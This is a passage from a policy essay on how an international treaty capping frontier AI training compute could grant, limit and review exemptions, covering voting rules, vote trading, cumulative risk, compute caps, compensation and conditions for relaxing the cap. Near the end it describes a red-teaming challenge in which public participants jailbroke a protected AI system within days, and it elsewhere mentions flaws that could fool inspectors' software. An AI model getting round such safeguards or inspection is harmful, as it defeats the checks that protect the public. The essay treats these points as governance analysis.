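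*LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), which advised California on frontier AI policy, lists the main ways exemption procedures differ. A procedure can presume that applicants qualify or require evidence that they do. The applicant, an outside certifier or a regulator can decide, either by formula or by weighing factors. The exemption can be permanent or temporary, and it can begin automatically or only after a review.

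An international agreement also has to settle who may apply. If every company could apply directly, the council would spend its time on requests that the applicants' own governments would have rejected. It is better to let only governments apply, as with methyl bromide, because each then has to choose among its own industries and defend its choice to other governments. The drawback is that a hospital or start-up without connections in the ministry may never have its request considered.

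The World Trade Organization has a well-developed procedure for exempting a government from a trade rule, called a waiver. Under its founding agreement, the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (WTO, 1994), members have up to 90 days to consider a request. A decision to grant a waiver must state the exceptional circumstances that justify it, the conditions and the end date. The applicant must also explain why it can't achieve its aims within the rules. Hospitals seeking an exemption from an AI restriction should bear the same burden, so their request would be refused if their evidence was inconclusive.

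Weil and colleagues recommend the opposite rule for open-source models, which would be exempt until someone showed that they materially increase a specific risk, that milder restrictions would not be enough, and that the proposed restriction is narrow. This rule makes sense where a regulator can correct a mistake later, but it would be a poor one for training above a cap, because nobody can recall a published model.

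Applicants also need some protection from a council that never answers. In MIRI's early text, *Article IV* lets governments appeal against excessive delays, but the training article in Scher and colleagues' latest draft provides no appeal against an inspector who refuses to sign. A drafter could treat silence as refusal and let the applicant take the case to arbitration.

Nuclear inspections offer a model for this. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), each side names one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the panel's decision binds both sides. But a state cannot use arbitration to challenge a finding that the agency is unable to verify the state's nuclear material. The same limit would suit AI. Arbitrators could decide whether the hospitals' model counts as medical, but they should not be able to let a run restart if inspectors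 cannot check it.

### Ten votes out of fifteen

In MIRI's early text, a 15-member executive council would decide on exceptions by a two-thirds majority. According to *Article III* on the book's website, five members would be the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the other ten would be elected. An exemption would therefore need ten votes, and six could block it. The permanent members would have no veto, so the ten elected members could grant an exemption even if the United States and China both opposed it. That may be one reason the latest draft gives those two countries a veto.

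"Two-thirds" can also mean different things when some members are absent. The early text lets the council act with ten members present. The table applies four rules to an illustrative council of 15. The third rule comes from GATT, an older trade agreement, and the fourth is the WTO's current rule for trade waivers when members cannot reach consensus.

| Rule for granting an exemption | Votes needed if all 15 vote | Votes needed if only ten vote |
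|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members | 10 | 10 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 10 | 7 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast, including more than half of all members | 10 | 8 |
| Three-quarters of all members | 12 | Impossible |

Under the second rule, seven governments could exempt an industry while five others were absent. A drafter should count all members, including those absent, so that an unsure government can miss the vote without helping the applicant.

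Even a high threshold gives only limited protection if members trade votes. Suppose the council has 15 members, of which five have car industries, five have drug companies and five make industrial robots. Exempting an industry is worth $10 billion a year to each of the five members that have it, but the added risk costs all 15 members $4 billion each. Each exemption therefore brings a total gain of $50 billion and a total cost of $60 billion, so the council should refuse it. On its own, each exemption would get five votes and fail.

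But the car countries and the drug countries can agree to vote for each other's exemptions, and both then pass with ten votes. Each of these countries gains $10 billion and bears $8 billion in risk, for a net gain of $2 billion. Each robot country loses $8 billion, which leaves the council as a whole $20 billion worse off. If the robot countries then trade their votes on some other matter for an exemption of their own, every member gains $10 billion, bears $12 billion in risk and ends up $2 billion worse off than if nobody had an exemption.

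Vetoes do not prevent countries from trading exemptions. The United States and China could agree to exempt each other's favoured industries, and no other country could stop them. Rivals have reason to examine each other's requests closely, but less reason once each wants something from the other.

As a second safeguard, the early text requires the director-general to judge the exempt activity safe. Governments can't trade votes for that judgement directly, but the council appoints the director-general for four years, can dismiss them and decides whether they get a second term. A single, longer term would make it easier for the director-general to refuse an exemption.

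### How small risks add up

A council that considers one application at a time can easily accept more risk than it intended. Suppose it grants ten classes of exemption, and each carries an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious breach. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the council would have to limit each class to about 0.5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has the records to estimate the real ones.

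The result changes if the risks are linked. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that one flaw, such as a way to fool the inspectors' software, leads to breaches in all ten classes at once, and that each class also has its own 1 per cent chance of a breach. Each class still carries a risk of about 5 per cent, and the chance of at least one breach falls to 13 per cent. But there is now a 4 per cent chance of ten breaches together, which would almost never happen if the risks were independent. Breaches can also spread by imitation, since a government that sees a rival abuse one exemption has less reason to respect its own. Using different inspectors and methods for different classes would help against a shared flaw, but not against imitation.

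### Limiting the total

A sunset clause means that supporters of an exemption must win a vote to keep it, rather than opponents having to win one to end it. In MIRI's early text, decisions without a special rule need a simple majority, so withdrawing an exemption that has no end date would apparently take eight votes. If the exemption expires and renewal needs ten votes, six opponents could end it. The difference is larger in the latest draft, where either power can veto the technical body's decisions. If the veto covers withdrawals, the United States could protect an American company's exception indefinitely. With an end date, the exception would lapse unless both powers accepted a new one.

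Expiry dates do little if renewal is automatic. At least once a year, the WTO reviews any waiver that lasts more than a year, checking whether the exceptional circumstances still exist and whether the holder has met the conditions. It can then extend, change or end the waiver. The ozone exemptions shrank partly because growers had to keep showing that they had no substitute. For AI, renewal has to cover use of the finished model as well as further training, or the hospitals could train a model once and keep using it after the exemption expires.

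A cap on total exempt computation deals with accumulation more directly. Nuclear safeguards have a similar cap for small uses. NRC's *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*, a rule of the US nuclear regulator, lets the government ask the IAEA to exempt material such as gram quantities in measuring instruments, but the exempt material must stay within the limits in the safeguards agreements. The standard limit is one kilogram of plutonium for a whole country, so a government that diverted all of it would still be well short of the eight or so kilograms that the IAEA assumes a bomb takes.

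The parties to an AI agreement could choose a total on the same principle. They might, for example, allow 10²⁵ FLOP of exempt training a year, enough for five runs the size of the hospitals'. Carmakers would then have a reason to question a weak medical application, because it would use up computation they wanted. This would make vote trading harder. The total would have to fall as training methods improved. It should also include military runs, since even a state that withdraws submarine fuel from nuclear inspection has to report how much it has withdrawn.

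Fees would discourage weak applications too. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes giving companies allowances that they could save or sell, for the computation they use to run models. The proposal is meant to improve efficiency, and two features would need to change for exempt training. A company that could save its allowances might use several years' worth in one very large run. An open auction would also favour the richest bidders. At $2 per chip-hour, the hospitals' run costs about $2.5 million, so an AI company with billions at stake could outbid them. Fees are safer among applicants that the technical body has already approved, with part of the total reserved for public projects.

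Some exemptions need a review before they expire. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* would cap the production of AI chips and robots but exempt consumer computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer computers seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, the plan might restrict them too or have manufacturers redesign their chips so that nobody could train AI on them. The advantage of such a trigger is that a review can start without the votes of those who benefit from the exemption.

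The trigger for reviewing training exemptions should depend on what AI can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. A treaty could require a review of every exemption once the amount of AI research done by AI passed an agreed level. Companies would then have a reason to report low figures, so the outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed would have to check them.

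A review may take months, so the agreement also needs to allow emergency suspensions. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's board can demand immediate action from a state even if the state has already started a dispute procedure. An AI authority could similarly suspend the hospitals' run first and hear their objections afterwards. If the suspension proved to be a mistake, the authority could use its fee income to pay the hospitals for the lost time. This would be fair to the hospitals and would make officials less afraid to act on incomplete evidence.

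### Paying people instead of exempting them

Governments can also refuse an exemption and compensate whoever loses by the refusal. This costs less than granting the exemption when the expected harm is large compared with the applicant's loss. In the earlier example, an exemption is worth $2 billion a year to one developer and causes $10 billion a year in expected harm. Everyone else could pay the developer the full $2 billion and still be $8 billion better off. If the expected harm were only $200 million, paying $2 billion to avoid it would be a waste, and the parties should grant the exemption unless inspections cost more than the remaining $1.8 billion gain.

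Governments would still be hard to persuade to pay, because the $2 billion would appear in a budget while no finance ministry records the $10 billion risk, and each government would prefer that the others paid. Companies would also exaggerate their losses. Any developer could claim that it had been about to train a very profitable model, so payments should cover only documented losses, such as contracts signed before negotiations began. Even those could be enormous, since Anthropic alone has committed to pay $441 billion for computing capacity. Letting companies keep selling existing models would cost far less than buying them out.

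Access to an approved model is often the cheapest form of compensation. The hospitals want a model mainly to improve diagnoses. One approved model could serve them and thousands of other hospitals for the cost of running it, while thousands of exemptions would each need inspectors. Access would not be enough if no approved model could diagnose rare diseases well. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to states that join, but a government that fears being cut off in a crisis will want the computers on its own territory.

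Plan A relies on shared revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how each state would auction permits to build robots and AI chips and pay the money out to its people as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies could trade the permits. The paper compares this to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and notes that companies would find the permit charge harder to evade because they pay it before they build. Ownership of the robots would stay concentrated, though, because people would receive only a share of the proceeds.

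In the scenario, a robot permit costs about $200,000 in 2032, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Permits for 10 million robots would raise $2 trillion, or nearly $6,000 for each American. A summary by Rodriguez and Cox says that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario, so the dividend would have to replace wages as well as win support for the cap. If each country kept the revenue from its own permits, those with little AI industry would receive almost nothing. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

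Money is least useful for persuading armed forces to stop. A defence ministry that wants a better model than its rival's would not stop in exchange for payment, but it might if it had proof that the rival had stopped too.

### Relaxing the limit for everyone

An applicant can also wait for the limit itself to loosen. Finke's 2026 paper examines when that should happen. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement to cap training computation, and that they raise the cap in steps. A relaxation condition is a condition for raising the cap, and a termination condition is one for ending the agreement completely.

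Finke judges such conditions by four criteria, in order of importance. Accuracy means a condition is satisfied only when the danger has fallen. Preservation of sovereignty means a state can still leave if it changes its mind. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been satisfied, and precedent means something similar has worked before. The table gives Finke's grades for seven options.

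| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
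| Conditions written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with things like cyberattacks and unemployment. It is the only option graded high for accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to measure it. Incidents are graded high for verifiability, which looks generous because Finke also points out that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

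Finke therefore recommends a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is sensible given how little anyone knows now, but a government that wants the limit gone could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. As a possible remedy, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions. Drafters could also keep the limit in force until the parties agree on something else, though fewer states might then sign.

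A state could withdraw earlier, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke gives the example of a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the signatories would be free to respond by the time the newcomer could start training. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 per cent had shorter notice periods. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. One danger is that a state that withdraws keeps its exempt models, so licences should specify what happens to them during those four months.

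Companies will try to satisfy the letter of any condition for relaxing a limit, because each month of earlier release is worth a lot to them and meeting the condition is only a sign of safety. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat every test within five days. A treaty that required only the testers' result would have relaxed its limit for a system that failed the public challenge. A company could produce such a gap without cheating, by spending its money only on defences against the attacks that the condition mentions. The new organisation could keep its tests secret, change them often and retain the right to refuse, but its decisions would then be harder to predict.

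Relaxing a limit is a larger step than exempting someone from it. If the council exempts the hospitals, it allows one run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, monitored by inspectors. If it raises the cap from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴, every developer can train a model of that size for any purpose. The hospitals would no longer need an exemption or lobbyists to defend it, and no competitor could complain of favouritism. But the council could not easily reverse the decision once dozens of companies had trained such models. It therefore needs evidence that the whole world can cope before it relaxes the limit, rather than evidence about a single applicant, as for an exemption.

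OpenAI's proposal to loosen limits in steps falls between the two. As Kaplan describes it, each company could adopt the same limits and promise not to cross each one until its own ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. The first company to reach it could then move ahead while the others waited, so the general rule would in effect exempt one company for a time. This would reward safety research but also give every company a strong reason to reach the milestone before its rivals. A treaty could let the first company's success count for everyone only if that company shared its safety methods and the others showed that they could use them.
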